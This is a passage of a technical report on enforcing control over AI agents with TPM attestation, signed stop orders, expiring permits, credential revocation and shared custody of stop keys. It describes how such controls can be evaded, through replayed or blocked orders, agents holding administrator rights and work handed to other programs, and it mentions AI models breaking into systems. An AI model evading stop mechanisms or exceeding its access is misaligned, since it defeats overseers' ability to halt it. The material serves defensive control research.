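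Microsoft's key belonged to the issuer of identities, so whoever held it could sign credentials for any user. A company that issues credentials to a fleet of agents has a similar key, and a thief who copies it can impersonate every agent in the fleet and invent new ones. The issuer's key therefore needs to be guarded more like a stop key, even though it has to sign all day.

Microsoft's September 2024 progress report on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, stated that the company's consumer and business login systems now generate, store and automatically replace their token-signing keys in Azure Managed HSM. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service, which requests signatures from the HSM, into virtual machines isolated by a trusted execution environment, and was moving the business one. An intruder who controlled the signing service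 could have used the HSM to obtain valid tokens without copying a key.

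## How a TPM holds keys and reports what a machine is running

An HSM cannot check whether the computer requesting a signature is still running the software its owner installed. A TPM can help check this because it is part of the computer and receives a hash of each main program at startup. It can sign a report of those hashes for a verifier, the party that checks the report and decides whether to accept it. It can also block the use of a key when the hashes don't match the expected values.

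A TPM lets an operator find out what a machine has loaded before trusting it with an agent identity key or a permit to run, but it does not stop bad software from loading. According to the Trusted Computing Group's architecture specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a TPM lets an independent party determine whether the core that enforces the system's security has been compromised. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists newer versions, the latest from March 2026, but the group still maintains the 2019 text and published *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) in August.

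### From the manufacturer's key to the agent's key

Every TPM holds a few large random numbers, called seeds, that never leave it. It uses one seed to derive its endorsement key, a key pair unique to that TPM. The manufacturer normally certifies the public half before shipping, to show that the TPM is genuine. Red Hat points out that this works only as long as the manufacturer protects its own signing keys.

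The endorsement key is normally used to decrypt messages, not to sign reports, so the owner creates one or more attestation keys for signing. This is partly for privacy. The endorsement key is unique and lasts as long as the seed, so if a machine signed everything with it, any two services could compare records and see that they had dealt with the same machine.

A TPM will not use an attestation key to sign a report that the TPM did not produce. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could write a false report, have the TPM sign it, and send it to the verifier. The TPM begins every report it generates with a fixed marker. When a program submits outside text for signing, the TPM checks the first few bytes and will not sign the text with the attestation key if they match the marker.

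An agent identity key, or a stop key kept in a TPM, would be an ordinary signing key, which signs whatever an authorised program submits. TPMs have little memory, so the computer usually stores such keys on its disk, encrypted under a parent key that depends on another of the TPM's seeds, and loads them into the TPM for use. The creator can mark a key as fixed to its TPM, which rules out any copy, or allow the TPM to export an encrypted copy to another TPM as a backup. The attestation key can sign a statement about an ordinary key on the same TPM, including whether it is fixed there, so an outsider can check this without relying on the owner.

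A stop key fixed to one TPM would be easy to lose, because it would be destroyed if the circuit board failed or if someone cleared the TPM for a new owner. Clearing replaces the seed that protects the owner's keys but leaves the endorsement key in place. Microsoft compares this to changing the locks on a house while its address stays the same. An operator who sells a server should therefore also remove its endorsement key from any list of approved machines, since the new owner's TPM will still have that key.

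### Enrolling a machine

The manufacturer's certificate covers the endorsement key, but the reports come from an attestation key that the owner created later. Enrolment links the two. Because the endorsement key does not sign, the verifier tests whether the TPM can decrypt something:

1. The machine sends the verifier the public half of its endorsement key, with the certificate, and the public half of its attestation key, with that key's settings.
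2. The verifier traces the certificate to a manufacturer it trusts. It also checks that the attestation key is restricted to reports the TPM produces and is fixed to its TPM.
3. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only the endorsement key can unlock it. The encrypted package also names the attestation key by a hash of its public half and settings. The standard calls this operation MakeCredential.
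4. The machine passes the package to its TPM, which unlocks it, checks that it has loaded the named attestation key, and only then releases the secret. This operation is ActivateCredential.
5. The machine returns the secret. The verifier accepts the attestation key and can issue a certificate for it.

Suppose a forger owns a genuine TPM and wants to enrol an attestation key made in software, which he could use to sign false reports. If he describes the key's settings truthfully, the verifier rejects the key at step 2. If he marks the key as fixed to the TPM, step 4 fails because the TPM will not load a key with that marking from outside. If he sends the verifier one description and the TPM another, the hashes differ and the TPM does not release the secret.

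The check at step 2 is essential because a TPM will release the secret for any suitable key it has loaded, including one that the forger also holds in a file. A verifier that skipped the check could enrol that key and then accept reports written entirely in software.

Microsoft's Device Provisioning Service, which connects devices to its Azure cloud, uses a variant of these steps. The device's maker can upload the public endorsement key in advance. When the device first connects, the service encrypts a random secret twice, first with the public storage key of the TPM's current owner and then with the public endorsement key. The device can recover the secret only if its TPM holds both private keys, and it uses the secret to sign its next login.

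Enrolment shows that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM, but not which computer contains that TPM. The computer's manufacturer can show this by signing a platform certificate that records which TPM it installed in that computer. Without this certificate, a verifier that approves servers by model or location would accept a genuine TPM in the wrong machine.

### Recording what the computer loads

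In measured boot, each program that runs during start-up hashes the next one before handing over control. The hash is called a measurement, and the program sends it to the TPM, which keeps a running record in platform configuration registers. A typical TPM has 24 of them. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set a register directly. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a measurement, and the TPM then applies this rule:

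new value = H(old value joined to measurement)

H is a hash function. Real registers commonly use SHA-256, which outputs 256 bits, but this toy version uses two-digit numbers. H joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, squares it and takes the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system, has the measurement 41, and the kernel has the measurement 68.

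- The first program to run measures the boot loader. The TPM joins 00 and 41, and 41² mod 97 = 32, so the register now holds 32.
- The boot loader measures the kernel. The TPM joins 32 and 68, and 3268² mod 97 = 27, so the register now holds 27.

The table also shows two other start-ups, one in which the same measurements arrive in reverse order and one in which an intruder has altered the kernel, changing its measurement from 68 to 70.

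| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader (41), kernel (68) | 32 | 27 |
| Kernel (68), boot loader (41) | 65 | 18 |
| Boot loader (41), altered kernel (70) | 32 | 8 |

Order matters because each result becomes part of the next input, so a verifier that expects 27 can detect both a changed program and an unexpected order.

The altered kernel cannot remove its own measurement, because the boot loader recorded it before the kernel started and the TPM has no command to undo an extension. If the altered kernel sends the unaltered kernel's measurement, 68, the TPM joins 8 and 68 and the register moves to 25. To reach 27, the kernel would need to send a measurement that produces 27 from 8. Someone who tried all hundred two-digit numbers would find two that work, 06 and 43. With SHA-256, no known method would find one in a realistic time.

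Restarting the computer resets the register, but it also makes the boot loader measure the kernel again. Software can reset certain registers without a restart, so a verifier should not rely on those for evidence about start-up.

No earlier program can measure the first one that runs, which the Trusted Computing Group calls the root of trust for measurement. Its job is small in principle, but according to the group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a processor may have to load its internal code and start its memory controller before it can measure anything, and everything that runs by then has to be trusted too. The manufacturer can either make the first program permanent, so that nobody can fix a flaw in it, or allow only updates that it has authorised. An attacker who changes this program can make it send the TPM the measurements of legitimate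 software while loading something else.

### Asking for a quote

A register value such as 27 means little on its own, so the computer also keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements with notes such as the name and version of the boot loader. The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit. The verifier can detect an edit by comparing the log with a signed copy of the register values, which is called a quote. To obtain and check one:

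1. The verifier sends a nonce and lists the registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM hashes the values of those registers together, adds the nonce and signs the result with the attestation key.
3. The machine returns the quote, the register values and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the attestation key it enrolled, and checks that the nonce is the one it just sent.
5. It repeats the calculation from the log, starting at 00, and checks that it arrives at the values in the quote.
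6. It compares each measurement in the log with reference values, which the software's maker publishes and signs.

If the intruder changed the kernel's entry in the log from 70 to 68, step 5 would produce 27, but the quote was based on 8. If the intruder left the log unchanged, the check against the reference values would fail because no maker had published 70. A quote saved before the break-in would contain an old nonce. These checks do not detect a machine that relays another machine's genuine answers.

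An uncompromised machine can also fail verification if a register changes at the wrong moment. The quote contains only a hash of the selected registers, so the machine has to read the values separately, and a register may change between the two steps. The machine can check the values against the quote before sending them and request a new quote if they don't match.

A server with a stop check could go through this process before receiving a permit to run. The verifier would compare the measurement of the program that enforces stops with that of the approved version, and the permit service would refuse a permit if someone had removed or replaced that program. This works only if the measurements extend to the stop program, which on most computers starts well after the kernel.

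### Keys that work only after an approved start

A quote leaves the decision to a remote verifier, but a TPM can also enforce a rule itself, through a policy that the owner attaches to a key when creating it. The policy's conditions may include a password, a time limit, a signed approval from another party or particular register values. The TPM stores the policy as a single hash.

To use the key, a program has the TPM check the conditions one at a time. For each condition that holds, the TPM extends a running hash the same way it extends a register. It signs only if the final hash matches the one attached to the key and the registers have not changed since the policy check.

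Suppose the operator creates agent 17's identity key on a server whose register holds 27 after a clean start, and attaches a policy that requires 27. An intruder then replaces the kernel with one that disables the stop check, so the register holds 8 after the next start. When the agent's software asks for a signature to log in to a customer database, the TPM compares the register with the policy and refuses. The agent can no longer prove its identity, and the refusal requires neither a verifier nor a network connection. If the intruder restores the original kernel, the key works again, but the altered kernel is no longer running.

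A TPM key can also have its own password, and a separate option controls whether that password alone is enough to use the key. If the operator leaves the option on, any program with the password can bypass the key's policy. Nobody can change an existing key's policy, because outsiders may have accepted the key based on it. The policy and the password option are both part of the key's public description, so a verifier can check them before accepting the key.

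Sealing applies the same kind of policy to data, such as a disk-encryption key. The TPM encrypts the data and releases it only when the registers match the policy. Sealing protects a signing key less well than keeping the key inside the TPM under a policy, because the TPM releases a sealed key into ordinary memory, where an intruder can copy it.

The operator can also use the registers to lock a key on purpose. Any extra measurement changes a register's value, so a monitoring program that detected a break-in could extend the register with an arbitrary number, making agent 17's key unusable until the server restarted. Malicious code could do the same to take the agent offline, since the standard allows registers to accept measurements without a password.

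### Surviving a software update

Suppose a routine update changes the kernel's measurement from 68 to 75. The register now ends at 44, and agent 17's key stops working although nobody has tampered with anything. The Trusted Computing Group calls this brittleness. An operator who had to replace every agent's key after every update would probably stop using the register check.

The standard solves this with a signed policy. The key's policy names an approver's public key instead of a fixed register value. Before the update, the approver signs a statement that a policy requiring 44 is acceptable. After the update, the server gives the statement to the TPM, which checks the signature, confirms that the register holds 44 and counts the condition as met. The identity key and its policy stay the same, so the services that recognise agent 17 need no changes.

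But the old approval for 27 remains valid. If the update fixed a security flaw, an intruder could reinstall the old kernel, break in through the flaw and still use the key. The standard has a stricter version in which the TPM's memory holds the one current policy. Writing a new policy there revokes the old one, but the operator has to do this on every machine for every update.

| Policy on agent 17's key | After the update | If an intruder reinstalls the old kernel |
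|---|---|---|
| Fixed register value | Key stops working | Key works |
| Value signed by an approver | Key works once the approver has signed | Key works |
| Value stored in the TPM's memory | Key works once the operator has rewritten the memory | Key stays locked |

With signed policies, whoever holds the approver's private key controls which software can use the fleet's agent identity keys. A thief who copied that key could approve a tampered kernel on any server he had broken into. The key is needed only when software changes, so, like a stop key, it can stay in an HSM that requires several people to approve its use.

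### What a genuine attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is safe. If the operator has listed the hash of a badly written stop check as approved, a verifier will accept it. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 article on AI argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something such as an audit. The article suggests that a software vendor pay for one audit that all cloud customers can rely on, or publish its programs along with a public log that nobody can alter afterwards. The log would prevent a cloud operator from installing a malicious version and hiding the evidence, though it would not show that anyone had read the code. Without such measures, a state could force the operator to install a compromised version, and the customer would see only an unexplained hash.

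Boot measurements can also miss later break-ins, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights, and a server may run for months between restarts. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure files as programs open them and record the results in another register. Red Hat describes a tool, Keylime, that checks both boot and file measurements remotely. File measurements may still miss an intruder who takes over a program already in memory, because that intruder may never open a new file.

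The table shows which changes on an agent's server would appear in each kind of record, assuming that IMA covers the files concerned.

| Change | Boot measurements | File measurements (IMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the kernel | Visible after the next start | Not needed |
| The agent downloads and runs a new program | Not visible | Visible |
| Someone swaps the AI model's weights file | Not visible | Visible when a program opens the file |
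| An intruder takes over a program in memory | Not visible | Usually not visible |
| The agent follows instructions planted in an email | Not visible | Not visible |

Measuring more of the machine would not change the last row. A hash of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can show that the server loaded the approved model, but not what that model will do when it reads a planted instruction or meets an obstacle. In the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the companies were running the models they intended to run, so an attestation of the weights would not have raised an alarm.

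Attestation also adds no security, the Trusted Computing Group warns, if the verifier only logs results where nobody checks them. The verifier has to use the results to grant or withhold something, such as a key or a permit, which makes false alarms expensive. A large AI cluster needs almost every component to work, and according to the group, one wrong result could mean rejecting hardware worth millions. If most failed checks turn out to come from harmless faults, operators will be under pressure to override them, including the ones caused by tampering.

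### Virtual TPMs

A virtual TPM offers a cloud customer the same commands as a TPM chip, including those for quotes and policies. But a program on the provider's host maintains its seeds, keys and registers as data. The Trusted Computing Group's 2024 overview assumes no hardware root of trust for a virtual TPM.

The customer therefore has to trust the provider's software to keep the seeds secret and different customers' virtual TPMs separate, and has to trust everyone who can administer the host. Someone who controls the host could copy an agent identity key even if it is marked as fixed to its TPM. They could also make the virtual TPM sign a quote for 27 when the virtual machine's measurements add up to 8. If they restored a copy of the virtual TPM saved before an update, the old policy in its memory would return and the outdated kernel would be accepted again.

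A virtual TPM can protect a key from an intruder who controls only the virtual machine, which is a more common problem than a dishonest host for a company running agents in the cloud. To guard against a dishonest host, the customer needs separate evidence about the host, signed by hardware that the host's software cannot control. Some providers run the virtual TPM inside a trusted execution environment, which moves much of the trust from the provider to the processor's maker. Plain software TPMs, which developers use for testing, have no such protection. Microsoft and the Trusted Computing Group advise against using them in production, and the group notes that anyone debugging one can read its secret keys.

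### Smaller chips and DICE

A server contains several computers besides its main processor. Disk controllers, graphics accelerators and the remote management controller each run their own software, which a quote from the server's TPM may not cover. Many of these parts are too small or too cheap to have their own TPM.

The Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for such parts. Each chip has its own secret number, which only the first code to run can read. That code measures the next layer of software, hashes the measurement with the secret to make a new secret for that layer, and then blocks access to the chip's secret until the next restart. Each layer does the same for the one above it and erases the secret it received. The layers also derive keys from their secrets and sign certificates for one another, forming a chain back to the manufacturer.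 If someone alters a layer, that layer and all those above it get different secrets and therefore different keys, so the altered software cannot authenticate as the original. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so a verifier has to expect a new identity after each one. DICE provides no general storage for other keys, so an agent identity key that should outlast updates needs a TPM or some other protected store.

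## Stop orders, expiring permits and revoked keys

A TPM can lock agent 17's identity key if the server starts with altered software, but it does nothing when a properly started agent begins to misbehave. In that case, the safety office can sign an order to halt the agent, refuse to renew the permit that lets its server run, or revoke the agent's identity key so that other services reject it.

### What a stop order contains

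The message "halt agent 17" is too short to be safe. It doesn't state when the office signed it, which public key the server should use to check it, or whether the agent's sub-agents (other agents it has started) must halt too. A usable stop order has six fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Agent 17 | Names the system that must stop |
| Scope | The agent and its sub-agents | Sets how much must stop |
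| Sequence number | 42 | Lets the server reject old orders |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 UTC | Lets the server reject late orders |
| Key identifier | Stop key 2 | Tells the server which public key to use |
| Signature | A number computed from the other five fields | Shows that the key's holder signed exactly this order |

The scope of a stop order can vary widely. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A broad stop is more likely to end an incident but disrupts more legitimate work. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will work, which requires first finding out where the incident comes from and who can stop it. If the office names the wrong agent, the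 server will still halt that agent, because the signature is valid.

The signature must cover all the other fields. If it left out the scope, someone on the network could change "this session" to "the whole fleet". The signer and verifier must also hash exactly the same text, including the spaces. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authenticating messages to agents, therefore sorts the fields and removes the spaces before signing.

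### The server's checks

On receiving the order, the server should:

1. Reject it if a field is missing or unreadable.
2. Look up the key identifier, and check that the key is still valid and may sign stop orders for this target.
3. Verify the signature.
4. Check that it runs the named agent.
5. Check that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted for that agent.
6. Check that the time is close to its own clock. *aiAuthZ* allows a difference of 300 seconds by default.
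7. Save the new number together with a note that agent 17 must stay halted, halt the agent, and send back a signed report.

The server should also report why it rejected an order, because the office can re-sign an order that arrived late but has to investigate a forged one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a program that checks signed human decisions about halted agents and returns a different error for a bad signature, an unknown signer, a revoked signer and a replayed message.

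The server must verify an order's signature before saving its sequence number. Otherwise anyone could send an unsigned order numbered 999,999, and the server would reject every genuine order that followed. The server must also save the number and the halt together. If it saved the number and crashed before halting the agent, it would restart with the agent running and reject the order as a duplicate when the office resent it.

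Orders to restart an agent need numbers from the same series as stop orders. Otherwise, an attacker could undo today's stop by replaying last month's restart order.

### Dropped and replayed orders

None of these checks helps if an attacker blocks the order, because agent 17 keeps running until the order gets through. When the office notices that no report has come back, it can try another network or telephone the data centre.

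An attacker can also cause a false stop by replaying an old order. Suppose the office halted agent 17 with order 42 and then let it run again. If the server keeps the last sequence number only in memory, a restart resets it to zero. The attacker can then resend the recorded order, which passes the sequence check because 42 is higher than zero. Only the time check can catch it, and that check fails if the attacker can set back the server's clock or force a restart within five minutes of the original order.

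The server therefore has to store the number somewhere that survives a restart. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a program that vets requests from coding agents. The program writes each nonce to disk before accepting the request and refuses any request signed before it started up. The second rule would be risky for stop orders, because the server would refuse a genuine order signed during a restart. The office would have to keep sending newly signed orders until it received a report.

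### When silence stops the machine

With an expiring permit, an attacker who blocks messages causes a stop instead of preventing one. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the pedal or handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

Permits need their own protection against replay. If a permit allows 24 hours of operation, the machine's owner could present it again every day. In Petrie's chip design, the chip creates a new nonce for each permit and starts with no allowance whenever it powers on, so old permits no longer work. A permit with a fixed expiry time needs no nonce, but it needs a clock that the agent cannot set back.

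How quickly a permit system stops a machine depends on the permit's lifetime, *L*, and the time between renewals, *r*. With *L* = 24 hours and *r* = 6 hours, a server that renews at 06:00 is due to renew again at noon, and its current permit lasts until 06:00 the next day.

- If the office decides at 06:01 to refuse all further renewals, the server can still run for almost 24 hours. The longest run after a refusal is therefore *L*.
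- If the network fails at 11:59, just before the noon renewal, the permit has about 18 hours left. In the worst case, the server therefore survives an outage of only *L* − *r*.

This assumes that the server tries again as soon as the network returns. The table shows the effect of other choices.

| Permit lifetime (*L*) | Renewal interval (*r*) | Longest run after refusal | Outage survived in the worst case | Signatures per second for 10,000 machines |
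|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | 0.1 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 0.5 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 2.8 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 11 |

Renewing permits more often helps machines survive outages but does not make them stop sooner. Only a shorter permit lifetime does that, and it also leaves less time to repair a broken connection. An operator cannot configure a fleet to stop within an hour of a refused renewal and also keep running through a day offline.

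In a permit system, ordinary faults can halt machines nobody wanted to stop. If the permit service failed, the whole fleet would eventually shut down, including agents doing urgent work. Long permits reduce this risk but expire too slowly for an emergency. The break-ins by Anthropic's models came from runs of about 10 to 34 hours, so a 24-hour permit issued just before the start would have allowed the shorter runs to finish.

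Much shorter permits are practical when other services check them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes an agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair software and then begins to introduce security flaws. The operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents hold login tokens that are valid for an hour and continue to publish bad code. In Deochake's design, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity, and the service checks the heartbeat with a stored public key and its own clock. Once the parent stops, all its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, even if the service is cut off from the operator. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all of them lost access within the predicted time.

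The sub-agents can keep computing after that, but services that require a heartbeat will refuse them. The design does not detect misbehaviour, so someone has to notice it and shut down the parent. A thief who copied the parent's heartbeat key could keep the sub-agents working until services were told to reject the key, so Deochake assumes that secure hardware holds it.

Some companies apply the same principle to their staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a monitor that alerts responders when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. According to Scribner, the responders must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

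### Ways to revoke a credential

Revocation leaves agent 17 running but signals to services that they should stop accepting it. The agent typically logs in with its identity key and receives a token, which it presents with each request. Services can detect in several ways that the token or the key is no longer valid.

| Method | How it works | Delay | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
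| Short-lived credentials | The issuer refuses to give the agent a new token | Up to the token's lifetime | All agents lose access as their tokens expire |
| Revocation list | Services regularly download a list of cancelled credentials | Up to the time between downloads | Services rely on an old list or refuse everyone |
| Live status check | The service asks the issuer about each request | Almost none | Services refuse everyone or accept tokens unchecked |
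| Shared Signals | The issuer sends a notice to subscribed services | Nearly none | The notice does not arrive |

Tokens under OAuth, a common standard for granting access, usually last 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that if a protocol for agents sets no limit on token lifetime, a thief can keep reusing a stolen token.

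Revocation takes effect fastest with live checks, but these slow down every request. A token that a service can check without contacting anyone is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026).

Shared Signals, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets services learn of revocations without a query for every request. The foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes it as a protocol for sending security events, including revocations, in near real time. In Ganesan's design, the program that holds an agent's keys also subscribes to these events, and it destroys the keys when the company's login service revokes them. An attacker can block these notices, just as he can block a stop order, so services still need short-lived tokens.

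### How long a revoked agent can still act

The remaining time depends on the token's lifetime, *T*, and the polling interval, *p*, between downloads of the revocation list. Suppose *T* is 60 minutes, *p* is 5 minutes, and a rogue agent, or a thief with its key, obtained a token just before the operator revoked the key.

- A service that looks only at the expiry time accepts the token for up to *T*, or 60 minutes.
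- A service that downloads the list accepts it for up to *p*, or 5 minutes.
- If only the token issuer downloads the list, the agent can obtain one more token just before the next download and use it until it expires. The limit is then *p* + *T*, or 65 minutes.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, measured the polling delay in a program that changes cloud systems on behalf of agents, so that the agents need no lasting credentials. The program checked for revocations every 5 seconds. Revocations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most, close to the predicted half interval and full interval. When the researchers simulated a cut connection to the revocation service, the program refused all requests once its stored information was 5 seconds old.

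For each change on AWS, however, the program obtains a temporary AWS credential, and the shortest AWS offers lasts 15 minutes. A thief who stole one just before the revocation could use it for about that long, but only within its narrow permissions.

These delays begin only when someone revokes the key, and the operator first has to notice the problem. If a thief copies a key at 09:00, an alarm sounds at 09:40 and staff revoke the key at 09:50, the 65-minute case ends at 10:55, 115 minutes after the theft. At 5,000 requests a day, the rate of a busy agent, that is time for about 400 requests, and a thief in a hurry could make many more. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore recommends tokens that permit only a fixed number of operations. A token good for 20 operations limits the harm even if the revocation arrives late, as long as the services that accept it keep a common count.

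Automatic revocation can shorten the response to an attack, but it can also cut off a legitimate agent that makes a poor choice. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a gateway (a program that checks incoming requests) revoked any agent that used a planted fake credential. Three attacking agents lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the gateway served the fake credential, and it refused all 58 of their later requests. Each agent had its own identity, so the others kept their access. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the planted one instead, and the gateway revoked it too.

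### What revocation cannot reach

Revoking a credential does not affect a session that is already open if the service checks credentials only at login. After the operator revoked its key, Agent 17 could keep using a database connection it had already opened until the database closed it.

Work that the agent has already handed over can also continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that makes a reservation with one provider and queues a message to complete it. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit, but another program later reads the message and completes the reservation. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in three runs where the operator had only cancelled the task or only withdrawn the authority behind it. The action failed when the service that performed it had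 also been told to refuse anything based on the old authority.

An agent with a revoked key can still do things that need no credential, such as running programs on its own server, reading files it has already downloaded and using websites that require no login. Anthropic's models got into some systems through interfaces that required no login. MuleSoft's product blocks the credentials an agent needs, so the company's claim that its "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it" can be true only for systems that check those credentials.

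Copies and sub-agents with other credentials are even harder to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent should also invalidate every credential derived from its own, including those of its sub-agents. A service can enforce this by checking a token's parent, that parent's parent, and so on, but longer chains take longer to check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation largely unsolved for chains of tokens that services check offline. Even a complete chain omits credentials that the agent stole or that belong to someone else.

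A copy on other hardware may not need any of the operator's services. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but are unsure whether it is technically feasible to shut down a system that has spread widely across personal computers. A stop order or a permit would help there only if those computers also checked for one.

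### Stolen keys, lost keys and cut networks

The next table compares what happens when something goes wrong with each method. For revocation, the key is the issuer's key, which signs agents' credentials and revocation notices.

| Method | A thief copies the key | The operator loses the key | Someone cuts the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The thief can halt every machine that trusts it | Nobody can order a stop | Machines keep running |
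| Expiring permit | The thief can keep machines running against the operator's wishes | All machines stop within *L* | Machines stop after between *L* − *r* and *L* |
| Revocation | The thief can give a revoked agent new credentials or cut off legitimate agents | Agents lose access as their credentials expire | Revoked agents keep access for a time, or all agents lose it |

Theft of a stop key is disruptive, but the first false order reveals it. A stolen permit key may go unnoticed for much longer, because the only sign is that some machines keep running. Petrie suggests using different permit keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not unlock them all.

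An operator can combine stop orders and permits. A stop order takes effect within seconds when the network works, and if an attacker blocks it, the permit still expires within *L*. The two should use separate keys, and machines should obey a stop order even while they hold a valid permit. To keep a machine running, an attacker would then have to block the stop orders and steal the permit key. The combination doesn't prevent unwanted stops, because a thief with the stop key or a long network outage can still cause one.

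### The machine that has to obey

An HSM protects only the signer, but a stop order also depends on a receiver that checks it correctly and that the agent cannot alter. A check on agent 17's server is not enough if the agent has administrator rights there. The agent would have less control over the revocation of its key, because the services that enforce it run on other people's machines.

The stop controls built into agent software are a poor substitute for an outside check. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

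*Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host computer. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted boundary. The agent's administrator rights on the host should not extend to such a device, but the operator also has to trust the device.

The operator also needs to confirm that the stop worked. A server under the agent's control could send a correctly signed report that agent 17 has halted while the agent keeps running. The safety office should therefore compare the report with evidence from outside the server, such as its power use, its network traffic and the request logs of the services that agent 17 normally calls.

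## Who holds the stop key and who can lift a stop

So far the safety office has held the stop key alone. Dividing control among several people protects against a dishonest officer and a lost key. But the best way to divide control for stopping a system works badly for restarting it.

### Ways to divide control of a key

The simplest method is a quorum rule inside an HSM. The device holds the whole key and signs only after, say, three of five people have approved with their smart cards and PINs. Because the whole key is in one place, an attacker who found a firmware flaw like the one Campana and Bédrune exploited in 2019 could take it without any approvals.

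Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key itself. In a toy version, the key is 42 and all results are remainders after division by 97. The owner picks two random numbers, here 10 and 3, and forms the curve *y* = 42 + 10*x* + 3*x*². Each of the five holders receives one of its values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 55, 74, 2, 33 and 70.

- The first three holders can recover the key, because for those positions it equals 3 × the first share − 3 × the second + the third. That gives 165 − 222 + 2 = −55, which is 42 after adding 97. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.
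- The first two holders learn nothing on their own. The third share could be any of 97 numbers, and each would give a different key.

To sign an order, the holders must combine three shares on a machine, which then has the whole key and could copy it. Secret sharing therefore suits backups that only an HSM will reassemble.

With a threshold signature, the holders never combine their shares. In the toy RSA example, the private key was 2753 and the order's hash was 2790. Suppose one holder has a share of 1000 and another has 1753, which add up to the private key.

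- The first holder computes 2790^1000 mod 3233 = 1904.
- The second computes 2790^1753 mod 3233 = 3177.
- Anyone can multiply the results: 1904 × 3177 mod 3233 = 65, the same signature as before.

This version needs both holders. Real 3-of-5 schemes add Shamir's curve, so any three of the five holders are enough. If one machine created the key and then split it, that machine briefly held the whole key. Some schemes avoid this by having the holders generate their shares jointly.

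The five holders can also each have their own unrelated key, and the server counts the valid signatures. The server then knows who signed, and the operator can revoke one holder's key without replacing the others. But the server stores the counting rule, and an agent with administrator rights there could change it.

| Method | Where the whole key exists | What a thief needs for a 3-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
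| Quorum in an HSM | Always in the HSM | Three approvals and access to the HSM, or a flaw in it |
| Secret sharing | On the machine that reassembles it | Three shares, or control of that machine |
| Threshold signature | Nowhere, if the holders generated it jointly | Three shares |
| Separate keys | There is no single key | Three keys |

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

DNSSEC lets computers use digital signatures to check answers from the internet's directory of domain names. The chains of signatures lead back to one root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key in HSMs at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

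IANA normally uses the key four times a year, in a scripted event called a key ceremony. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part. In outline:

1. Staff and officers enter a secure room that no employee can open alone.
2. Two staff members each open one safe. One safe contains the HSM, and the other contains deposit boxes with the officers' smart cards. Each officer has the key to his or her own box.
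3. Three officers' cards activate the HSM.
4. The ceremony administrator loads a signing request from Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. Those present compare the request's hash with the one Verisign reads out.
5. The HSM signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next quarter.
6. Staff seal the HSM and cards in numbered tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

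A witness records the time of each step, and IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the video, script and logs. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. If all the HSMs failed, five of the seven volunteers would have to bring their shares together to recover the backups.

Two problems in 2020 tested these arrangements. In February a safe's lock failed, and the ceremony took place four days late, after a locksmith drilled the safe open. In April the pandemic stopped officers from travelling, so some posted their box keys to staff and watched by video. For that ceremony, the separation between officers and staff depended on the staff's honesty and the cameras. IANA also signed nine months of keys instead of three. Because its signatures expire, as permits do, signing further ahead gave it more time to get through a disruption.

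A ceremony takes hours to carry out and weeks to plan, which is far too slow for a stop order. It is better suited to creating, backing up, or replacing a stop key. IANA created a new root key in 2024 and scheduled the switch for October 2026 to give computers around the world time to install the new public key.

### Five holders and a 5% risk

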